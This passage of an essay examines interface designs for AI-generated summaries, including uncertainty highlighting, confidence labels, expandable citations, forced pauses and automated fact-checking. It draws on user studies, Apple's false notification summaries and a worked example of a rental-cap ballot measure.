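Marking only the doubtful claims takes no extra words. The best result for this approach is an old one, from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 120 people chose between cars with the help of GPT-3, which tended to give a wrong figure for one model's luggage space. Only 26% chose the right car when the answer had no marks, compared with 53% when low-confidence figures were highlighted in red and 58% when high-confidence figures were also highlighted in green. Many of those who saw the red figure asked GPT-3 again.

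Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Shading the words where the model's uncertainty was high raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but did not improve accuracy. When a diagram showed a score for each step of the reasoning, people clicked on links for 32% of questions, down from 56%. They seem to have relied on the diagram instead of checking.

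The difference is probably due to what was marked. In the car experiment, the marks were on the number that was wrong, and one more query could correct it. A language model's uncertainty about a word often has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking individual phrases, warns that a model can repeat the same false claim every time it answers, and that such claims look the most certain.

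Marking uncertain passages can also lower trust without making people more careful. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 Americans that used real AI Overviews on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime. Highlighting uncertain passages made people trust the answers less, even when other passages were marked as high-confidence, and they spent less time on the results.

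A label for the whole answer has little effect on how accurate people think the answer is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer with or without a label about confidence or sources. People rated accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the label said high confidence and 3.62 when it said low confidence. In interviews, some people thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that came from the source. One thought "very confident" meant that the system had already double-checked.

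Marks therefore suit a few specific claims that are more likely to be wrong and that the reader can easily check. A ten-minute check is worthwhile only if the marked claims are wrong more than a third of the time. The better rental summary doesn't need marks because it describes the uncertainty in words.

#### Detail on request

A short answer that expands into a longer one seems to avoid the conflict. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that expand in steps, from an excerpt to the evidence it cites. In a laboratory study, people who used these citations put in about as much effort as people who chatted with an AI about the papers, but wrote much better revisions of AI-generated claims.

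Those participants had a reason to look further. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she would click on a source, but not when "in a rush", and in Pew's records people hardly ever opened the sources of an AI Overview. The interviewees preferred details that open within the answer over pop-ups, and liked seeing the exact passage that supported a claim. These features would save hurried readers some effort, but many still won't open the details.

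The first layer therefore has to be fair by itself. A detail can move to the second layer only if readers who stop at the first will not be misled. In the rental case, the landlords' funding has to stay in the first layer, but the second could hold the unnamed funder, the jobs claim with its source, the text of the measure and the reviewers' explanations for the mixed results.

Another risk is that the second layer will reassure people who never look at it. Li and Aral found that reference links raised trust in AI answers by about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were real. A "show evidence" button could easily have the same effect.

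#### Making readers pause

Designers can also slow readers down, for instance by asking a question before showing the answer. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people in an earlier experiment with such interruptions accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most and didn't make the work feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although people thought it was more helpful. Combining the two brought no clear benefit.

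Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of interruption did not reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that making a chatbot harder to reach can lead people to use it less without thinking harder about its answers. One participant, for example, did the writing themselves when a timer locked them out.

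For news, a ten-second pause would take a million readers about 2,800 hours in total. On the earlier assumptions, errors in the rental summary would waste 90,000 hours of their time, so the pause would break even if it prevented about 3% of that loss. That is a small share, but ten seconds of thought can't tell readers about a review they have never heard of. A question might work better if the summary contained something to notice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Similarly, putting the two studies' conflicting results side by side, as the better summary does, gives readers a reason to pause without forcing them to.

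### Checking before the reader sees it

All these designs leave some of the work to the reader. A company can instead have software check a summary before it appears.

In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) describe a system they built to check and correct summaries. It splits a summary into claims and collects evidence for each from the original article, Wikipedia and a web search. Two models from different companies then score how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average score is above 0.5, a third model rewrites the claim, changing as few words as possible. The process can run up to three times.

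Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a deliberate error. The average factuality score, assigned by an AI judge, rose from 81 to 82 out of 100 overall and from 67 to 69 on the faulty summaries. The system left the accurate summaries unchanged, which is useful, but it also left most of the errors. When they replaced the rewriting model, the system made no changes.

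Three people with training in journalism or related fields also rated 50 of the summaries before and after correction. Their average score for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. That increase is hard to explain if the system edited only a small fraction of the summaries. If it had changed five of the 50, for example, those five would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points, on a scale where the largest possible gain is 4.

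The check took about a minute per summary. That would be acceptable for a summary that thousands of people will read, but waiting for it would use up a third of the voter's time. The system also reads only the first 2,000 characters of the article, and a study's limitations often appear later in a news report.

More importantly for the rental case, the system checks for contradictions. "Multiple reports show that short-term rentals raise rents by 2%" might well pass, because a web search would find more copies of the same wire report. The system would also fail to flag the missing review, since nothing in the summary contradicts it. A cross-check for contested issues would need to group the copies first, then check whether the summary omits any independent source.

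### When no summary is better

Sometimes even a careful summary isn't worth showing. In December 2024, Apple's AI feature for condensing phone notifications showed users a summary, attributed to BBC News, which said that the man accused of killing an American insurance executive had shot himself. He hadn't, and the BBC had never reported it. After complaints about this and other false headlines, Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025. It brought the summaries back with iOS 26 that September as an opt-in feature, with a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning.

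A headline is already a summary, so shortening it gains very little. If the AI version saves two seconds and believing a false headline wastes five minutes of the reader's time, the feature does more harm than good when more than about one summary in 150 is false. A summary that saves 20 minutes of reading about a ballot measure could be worth having at a much higher error rate. Apple's feature also combined several alerts into one, which saves more time but creates more opportunities to mix up the facts. The false version appeared under the BBC's name, so readers had good reason to trust it and later to blame the BBC for Apple's error.

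Making the feature optional is an improvement, but the warning, like any general warning, doesn't tell readers which headline to doubt.

Google has withheld AI Overviews from some searches for breaking news. In June 2026 the Reuters Institute reported that these searches showed a row of journalists' stories instead. This makes sense, because early reports often turn out to be wrong, there are few independent sources to compare, and readers can open a fresh article with one tap.

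The limit appears to be narrow. When NPR tested 30 questions about foreign propaganda a month later, AI Overviews appeared for 27 of them, although some of the false stories were only months old. A story can stop being breaking news long before anyone has established what happened. The number of independent sources would be a better guide than the story's age.

By that standard, a summarizer should sometimes decline to summarize a local ballot measure. If it had found only the article about 400 lost jobs, a 60-word summary of "the debate" would have been one side's campaign material. It could instead write, "The only coverage found comes from a site run by the cap's opponents. Here is the text of the measure." For a registration deadline, a link to the election office is more useful than a summary. But a reader who gets no summary may rely on a misleading headline instead, so the voter reading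 about the rental measure, whose ten articles include an independent review, is better off with a summary.

### Who decides what the voter needs to know?

Someone might object that leaving the 400 jobs out of the better rental summary is paternalistic. A voter who cleans tourist apartments for a living may care more about those jobs than about anything else in the ten articles.

Every summary leaves something out, as every headline does, but having to choose what to omit doesn't make the choice a good one. Newspaper editors make these choices in public, and papers that chose differently are on sale beside theirs. A chatbot chooses privately for each reader, and the same few companies make the choices for hundreds of millions of people.

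The objection is strongest when a summarizer leaves something out because readers might draw the wrong conclusion from it. Lack of space is a better reason, provided the summarizer applies the same standard to both sides and also leaves out unsupported figures from the cap's supporters. A developer could publish that standard so outsiders can test whether the product follows it.

Even then, reasonable people could edit the summary differently. They could replace "likely range: 0% to 4%" with "Opponents also predict job losses", which is also five words long. That would serve the cleaner better, but it would leave everyone else with a figure that looks more certain than it is. The range seems the better use of five words, because the summary already gives the 2% figure, which would mislead without the range, but makes no claim about jobs. If the cleaner asks the chatbot, "What about jobs?",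 the answer should include the figure of 400 and who published it.
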